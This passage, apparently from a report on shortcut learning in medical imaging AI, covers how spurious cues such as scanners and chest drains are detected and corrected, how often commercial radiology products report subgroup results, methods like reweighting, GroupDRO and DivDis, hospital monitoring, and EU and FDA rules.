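| Negative control | Hill, Koback and Schilling, beer and beans | Something the image cannot plausibly show | Whether images contain indirect information about it | A cue linked to the disease but not to the control |
| Subgroup labels | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, chest drains | A label for each subgroup and enough patients in it | Failures hidden by the average | A cue that defines a subgroup nobody labelled |
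| Dataset audit | Drenkow and colleagues, G-AUDIT | Recorded attributes | Which attributes a model could exploit | An unrecorded attribute, or several weak cues combined |
| Saliency map | DeGrave and colleagues, X-ray markers | The model and a viewer who knows what to look for | Where the output may be sensitive | Blur or contrast across the whole image |

External tests and cross-validation by site can expose a cue that nobody has thought of, because moving to another hospital changes many things at once. For the same reason, they don't identify the cue, and a drop in performance may have another cause, such as different labels. Matching, paired images and subgroup labels allow more specific conclusions, but the tester must choose what to match, change or label. Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing also requires such a choice, because it varies how strongly a network encodes a recorded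 attribute, such as age.

A cue can therefore go undetected if nobody suspects it and it has the same link to the disease in every archive. Chest drains were such a cue until a radiologist noticed them among the NIH classifier's mistakes. The radiologist could do this because the archive included some untreated patients and a drain is visible to someone who knows what it is. If a subtle difference in image processing matched the diagnosis perfectly, the archive would contain no such exceptions, and a radiologist would not be able to see the difference.

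Given these limits, a sensible order is to audit the recorded attributes before training, then use an external test to look for unexpected failures, and finally change or match the suspected cues to find out which ones affect the classifier's predictions. Passing all three checks makes a shortcut less likely, but only for cues that at least one check could have exposed.

### What a buyer can find out

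A hospital that buys a classifier usually has to rely on published tests. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age group, or race or ethnicity. Only 83 reported how well the product worked for any such group, and six of those did not say how many patients the groups contained. The remaining 77 studies, 14% of the total, cover 52 of the products.

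For 135 products, the review found only one study. The most studied product, the chest X-ray classifier Lunit INSIGHT CXR, had 34 studies, 16 of which included subgroup results. Race was the least reported characteristic, with only eight studies giving both patient numbers and performance by race. Neither newer studies nor those funded by the manufacturer were detectably more likely to report subgroup performance. The search ended in November 2024, so the review does not show whether reporting has improved since.

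Without subgroup results, the overall figures rule out very little. The sensitivities the review collected for Lunit's product averaged 84%, and women made up 47% of patients on average. By the formula above, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that made up 14% of patients, it could be zero. These are mathematical limits, not estimates of how the product performs. They assume the disease is equally common in all groups, because the formula depends on each group's share of the patients who have the disease.

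Even studies that analyze men and women separately may have too few patients to compare them. Walston and colleagues estimate that if a tuberculosis detector's sensitivity is about 90%, measuring it to within about 5 percentage points for each sex takes roughly 140 men and 140 women with the disease. At a prevalence of 10%, a study would need about 2,800 patients in total, but one that analyzed the sexes separately had only 1,232. By this kind of calculation, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may be too small.

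Cues other than age, sex and race also matter. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covered 20 radiology products approved in Japan. In the documents a buyer could consult, only three products had results by scanner manufacturer, and none had results by hospital. One product for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the manufacturer. Such differences can arise from image quality alone, so they don't show that the product used the scanner as a shortcut.

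A prospective trial, which follows patients from the time the classifier is used, could expose some problems that archived data cannot reveal. For example, it could include people with a collapsed lung before they have a drain inserted. These trials are rare. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, and found three evaluated by outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

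## What better data, training and monitoring achieve

A classifier gains nothing from a cue that doesn't predict the diagnosis in its training data. Careful data collection can therefore prevent shortcuts that no test would catch, including ones nobody has thought of. Developers who have to use existing data can adjust the training instead, but this requires a record of the cue, a small set of clean images, or images from the hospital that will use the classifier. After installation, a hospital can find some of the remaining faults by comparing the classifier's outputs with actual diagnoses.

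### Collecting data from ill and healthy patients in the same way

If a hospital randomly assigns patients to one of two scanners before anyone knows who is ill, the prevalence is the same on both scanners, apart from chance. The last term of the log-odds formula, logit P(Y=1|Z), is then also the same, so recognising the scanner doesn't help a classifier. Anything else that comes with the scanner, such as its noise, its software or its operators' habits, doesn't help either, even if nobody has recorded it.

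Random assignment is often impractical, but developers can get much of the benefit by recruiting everyone who arrives with the same complaint, instead of taking ill people from a ward and healthy volunteers from elsewhere. They should image people with and without the disease on the same machines in the same months. They should also use images taken before treatment, so that a chest drain can't reveal the diagnosis.

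Collecting data this way is slow and expensive. At a prevalence of 5%, a developer who wants 500 ill patients has to recruit about 10,000 people, compared with only 1,000 if they take 500 patients from a specialist ward and 500 healthy volunteers. Some patients also need treatment before anyone can take an image, so a dataset of untreated patients may leave out the most urgent cases. The data will also still contain links that exist in the population, such as older patients being ill more often than younger ones.

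Müller and Berens cite earlier evidence that avoiding confounders can improve a classifier's results on outside data, even if it means using fewer images. Consistent with this, the COVID-19 classifier trained at Henry Ford did better at every other site than the one trained on COVIDx.

Adding more hospitals is not a substitute, and Müller and Berens warn that merging their data can strongly link cue and diagnosis even in very large datasets. If all of a developer's X-rays come from one hospital, the hospital cannot serve as a cue. But if the developer has 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where the prevalence is 10% and adds 1,000 from a hospital where it is 40%, the new hospital contributes 80% of the ill patients and 40% of the others. Ranking patients by hospital alone then gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.4)/2, or 0.70. The experiments that varied pneumonia prevalence between NIH and Mount Sinai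 showed the same effect in real X-rays.

If the new hospital's prevalence had also been 10%, its images would have added variety without making the hospital a cue to the diagnosis. The developer can get the same effect by taking the same ratio of ill to healthy patients from both hospitals. But keeping one ill patient for every nine healthy ones at the new hospital would mean discarding about 333 of its 400 ill patients, and ill patients are usually the hardest to find.

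### Reweighting a known cue

Reweighting removes the link without discarding anyone. The developer wants the classifier to learn as if from a distribution Q in which diagnosis Y and cue Z are independent, each is as common as before, and the images for any combination of the two look the same as before:

Q(X,Y,Z) = P(Y) · P(Z) · P(X|Y,Z)

The training data follow P(X,Y,Z) = P(Y,Z) · P(X|Y,Z). To make them behave like data from Q, the developer multiplies each patient's contribution to the training error by the ratio of the two. The term P(X|Y,Z) cancels, which leaves

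weight = P(Y) · P(Z) / P(Y,Z) = P(Y) / P(Y|Z)

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) calls Q the nuisance-randomized distribution, and *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) uses the second form of the weight.

In the invented example from the first section, 400 of 1,000 ward patients and 20 of 1,000 clinic patients had pneumonia. Overall, P(Y=1) is 0.21, and each scanner imaged half the patients. The table gives the number of patients in each cell, the weight, and the weighted number.

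| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ward scanner | 400 × 0.525 = 210 | 600 × 1.317 = 790 |
| Clinic scanner | 20 × 10.5 = 210 | 980 × 0.806 = 790 |

The weighted prevalence is 21% on both scanners, so the scanner no longer predicts pneumonia. But the 20 clinic patients with pneumonia now count as much as the 400 from the ward, so anything unusual about those 20 has a large influence. By a standard approximation, (Σw)²/Σw², the 420 patients with pneumonia provide about as much information as 76 equally weighted ones.

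Developers can achieve a similar balance by repeating images from the rare combinations or by drawing equal numbers from every combination. Drawing equal numbers would leave only 80 of the 2,000 patients in this example. According to *Out-of-distribution Generalization*, earlier work found that this method gave more robust models than reweighting. It fails for cues with many dimensions, such as the texture of a whole image, because they have too many possible values to balance.

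*Nuisances via Negativa* suggests a way to estimate the weight when nobody has recorded the cue. The developer alters each image to destroy the signs of disease, for example by covering the mole in a skin photograph. The developer then trains a network to predict the diagnosis from what remains and uses its prediction in place of P(Y|Z). However, if some evidence of disease survives the alteration, the weights will also make the classifier rely less on that evidence.

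### Training for the worst group or removing the cue

Ordinary training minimises the average error. A classifier that misses pneumonia in all 20 clinic patients who have it is wrong about only 1% of the 2,000 patients, so these mistakes barely raise the average. Worst-group training, such as GroupDRO, instead focuses on whichever combination of diagnosis and cue has the largest error.

Just Train Twice trains a network once, then again with more weight on the images it got wrong. The method doesn't require a record of the cue for every training image, but developers have often used such records to choose the settings. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, report results on bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The method's accuracy in the worst group was 86.7% with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, but 62.5% with settings chosen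 by average accuracy.

In adversarial removal, the approach behind DANN, the main network learns to hide the cue from a second network that tries to predict it, by minimising

error in diagnosis − λ × error in predicting the cue

where λ sets the importance of hiding the cue. One difficulty is that signs of disease also reveal the cue when the two go together. In the ward example, the lung signs appear in 36% of images from the ward scanner and 21% from the clinic scanner, so the method penalises the network for using them. After reweighting, they appear in 28% of images from each scanner, and the conflict disappears.

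Makar and colleagues found this pattern when they predicted pneumonia from Stanford X-rays with sex as the possible shortcut. They used a related penalty that makes the model's features similar for both sexes. Without reweighting, the penalty kept performance fairly steady when the link between sex and pneumonia changed, but it reduced accuracy. Combining the penalty with reweighting gave better results under the changed link than any other method they tested.

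Disentanglement keeps information about the cue but separates it from information about the disease. The network splits its features into two parts and predicts the disease from one and the cue from the other. Training penalizes statistical dependence between the two parts.

### When a combination is missing

All these methods need examples of every combination of cue and diagnosis. If no clinic patient has pneumonia, P(Y,Z) is zero for that combination, so reweighting would divide by zero, resampling would have no images to repeat, and worst-group training would have no error to measure. The developer could still train on images from the ward alone, since the ward has patients with and without pneumonia.

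If every ward patient is ill and every clinic patient is healthy, adversarial removal would penalise a classifier for using real signs of disease as much as for using traces of the scanner. DeGrave and colleagues described this problem for the early COVID-19 datasets. The data would also provide no basis for disentanglement to separate out the features that belong to the disease.

Lee and colleagues tested this with pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In training, a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. When the test pictures mixed the pairs, models trained with GroupDRO or Just Train Twice identified the vehicle no better than guessing.

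### How well the methods work on medical images

Müller and Berens compared balancing, adversarial removal and disentanglement on handwritten digits and two medical datasets. In the Stanford X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was the patient's sex. In the retinal scans, the task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the cue was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail. In training, the cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of images.

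The table gives AUCs on test sets where cue and diagnosis were unrelated, and on test sets where their link was reversed. "Rebalancing" here means repeating images with rare combinations of cue and diagnosis.

| Training method | Lungs, no link | Lungs, reversed | Retina, no link | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
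| Adversarial removal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disentanglement by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Disentanglement by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Müller and Berens favour combining rebalancing with distance correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two sets of features are independent. But on the X-rays, rebalancing produced nearly all the improvement, and the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is much smaller than the variation between training runs. Disentanglement by mutual information did about as well as the combination but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for the combination.

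The combination hid the patient's sex better than rebalancing alone. A simple classifier could recover sex from the disease features with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone and 54% after the combination, compared with 50% for guessing. But the two methods performed equally well on the X-rays, so hiding sex more thoroughly brought no measurable benefit there.

On the retinal scans, the benefit was clear only when the cue matched the diagnosis in about 90% or more of the training images. The reversed test sets are also a harsher test than most real moves to a new hospital, and each experiment had a single cue that the researchers knew about.

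*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extended disentanglement by mutual information to separate a diagnosis or other target from several cues at once. In one experiment, networks classified brain scans as coming from people under 51 or over 57, with sex and the study that supplied the scan as cues. In another, they detected fluid around the lungs, with sex and age as cues. Each cue matched the target in 90% of training images. The table gives accuracy.

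| Training method | Brain, same link | Brain, reversed | Brain, no link | Lungs, same link | Lungs, reversed | Lungs, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 27% | 70% | 83% | 43% | 64% |
| Rebalancing | 92% | 82% | 87% | 78% | 70% | 76% |
| MIMM-X | 84% | 83% | 83% | 86% | 70% | 77% |

An earlier version of MIMM-X that handles one cue at a time reached only 46% on the reversed brain scans, so a network corrected for one cue can still rely on another. Rebalancing again performed well, and it did better than MIMM-X on brain scans with no link between the cues and the diagnosis. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing more than tripled the size of the training set, which made training slower.

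Rebalancing also becomes harder as the number of cues grows. A diagnosis and three cues, each with two possible values, give 16 combinations. With ten cues there are 2,048, and many of them will probably contain no patients. MIMM-X avoids counting combinations, but someone still has to name and record every cue.

### Learning from a small clean dataset

A developer who can't clean a whole dataset may be able to clean part of it. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, train a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the cue. They then train a "student" on the remaining images, which contain it. The student learns to match both the diagnoses and the teacher's predictions, including predictions read from the network's middle layers.

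They tested this on skin lesions, synthetic brain scans and Stanford X-rays of patients with and without a collapsed lung. For the X-rays and skin images, they added noise or a small square to the student's images as an artificial cue. In the main experiments, the teacher received 20% of the training images.

When the noise matched the diagnosis perfectly, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.46 on X-rays from Boston, while the student reached 0.73 and a network trained on data without any artificial cue reached 0.74. The student did much better when it matched the teacher's middle layers as well as its final predictions. On skin images, even a teacher trained on 56 images substantially reduced reliance on the cue.

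The method can work even when the cue matches the diagnosis in all the student's training images, because the teacher's images include ill patients without the cue. Worst-group training, tested using GroupDRO, performed poorly even when some images broke the link. With a square that matched the diagnosis in 95% of the student's X-rays, GroupDRO's sensitivity differed by 98 percentage points between images that fitted the link and images that contradicted it, compared with 9 points for the student. Boland and colleagues used the recommended settings for GroupDRO without tuning it to their data, so tuning might improve its result.

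The teacher's images have to be quite clean. The student did noticeably worse when the noise or a square in a fixed position appeared in only 5% of the teacher's positive images. Even the clean images were free only of the artificial cues. Chest X-ray collections contain many treated patients, as Boland and colleagues point out, so a teacher could still learn to rely on drains and pass this on to the student.

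### Learning several rules when the cue is unknown

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, does not need a record of the cue. It trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which learns its own rule for the diagnosis. The heads must all fit the training labels and give statistically independent answers on unlabelled images from the place where the classifier will be used. The developer then obtains diagnoses for a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

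Training minimises the sum of three terms:

1. the error of each head on the labelled training images
2. the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled images, multiplied by λ₁
3. the difference between the share of patients each head calls ill and the expected share, multiplied by λ₂

The second term encourages independence between heads rather than disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would still be using the same cue. The third term prevents a head from giving every patient the same diagnosis.

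Lee and colleagues used DivDis to detect collapsed lungs in the NIH X-rays. They trained two heads and used 16 labelled images to choose between them. Ideally, one head would respond to drains and the other to the air around the lung, and images of a few untreated patients would be enough to tell the two heads apart.

DivDis also identified tumours with 90.4% accuracy on lymph node slides from a hospital that had supplied no labelled training images, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. In another test, each type of bird always appeared against the same type of background in the training photographs. DivDis was right 82.4% of the time in the group where it did worst, compared with about 35% for the better of two independently trained networks.

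DivDis depends on unlabelled images in which the shortcut and the disease don't always coincide. If they always coincide at the new hospital too, heads that rely on different features will still agree. The number of heads also matters, but adding heads may not be enough when a feature is hard to learn. In one test, each picture combined four smaller ones, any of which predicted the label in training. With four heads, the best head reached only 53% on the hardest of the four, close to chance, while a network trained directly on it reached 69%. This is a concern for medicine, where the signs of disease are often harder to detect than the shortcut.

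### Testing and recalibrating at each hospital

A hospital can test a classifier on its own patients before relying on it. In the first section's example, 5% of patients at the new hospital had pneumonia, and the hospital scanned everyone on a ward-type machine. Among 1,000 of these patients, the classifier's probabilities would add up to about 342 cases, but only 50 patients would have pneumonia.

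Recalibration would fix this by dividing every patient's odds by about 12.7, the ratio of the odds of disease on the ward to the odds at the new hospital, though it would not improve the AUC. The hospital should also check the threshold for flagging patients, since an old threshold can miss nearly everyone with a condition, as Chapagai and colleagues found at Stanford.

A hospital with enough data could retrain the model instead, but the evidence doesn't favour any one way of doing so. A review by Phuntsho and colleagues found no consistent ranking among leaving a foundation model unchanged, updating a small part of it and updating all of it. Only 97 of the 322 formally published studies that made controlled comparisons included a version of the model that met the review's standard for external validation.

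### Why monitoring the images is not enough

Hospitals change after a classifier is installed, so a test of the classifier can go out of date. Drift monitoring compares recent data with earlier data and raises an alarm when they differ. The images and the classifier's outputs are easiest to monitor because there is no need to wait for diagnoses. But both can look normal while the link between cue and disease changes.

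Suppose the hospital that trained the ward and clinic classifier starts assigning patients to its two scanners at random. The patients, the machines and the disease stay the same. The classifier flags everyone with an output above 20%.

| Among 2,000 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the ward scanner | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with lung signs | 28% | 28% |
| Average output | 21% | 20% |
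| Patients flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pneumonia cases detected | 400 of 420 | 210 of 420 |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The classifier now misses half the cases, but the first four rows hardly change. A monitor that tracked lung signs separately for each scanner could detect that they had become less common in images from the ward scanner and more common in those from the other, but the hospital would have to suspect the scanner to look for this. If pneumonia left no visible signs, the images would not change at all, and no analysis of them could reveal the problem. Monitoring images can also cause false alarms, for instance when new software changes every image slightly without affecting the classifier's accuracy.

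The hospital therefore needs diagnoses as well, including for patients the classifier didn't flag. If doctors investigate only flagged patients, they may never learn about the missed cases. In the example, thoroughly examining 50 randomly chosen unflagged patients would find about one case before the change and about ten after it. Once the hospital knows the scanner is responsible, it can recalibrate each machine separately, which would raise the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70.

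### What regulators ask

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Developers must track how they collected the data and where it came from, examine it for biases that could affect health or safety, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must be sufficiently representative for the intended use and take account of the setting where people will use the system. A developer who took data on ill and healthy patients from different sources would find it hard to show that the data met these standards, although the article doesn't forbid this.

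These duties do not apply yet. In 2025, Boland and colleagues expected the Act to take effect in 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration is not binding. Boland and colleagues report that the agency asks manufacturers to explain how they measure performance, how they will deal with newly discovered sources of bias, and how they will tell users about possible biases. The guidance that Boland and colleagues cite covers planned changes to a device. In its original application, a manufacturer can describe future updates and the tests they must pass, then make those updates without applying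 again. In January 2025, the agency also published broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which recommended reporting results for subgroups of patients and monitoring performance in use.
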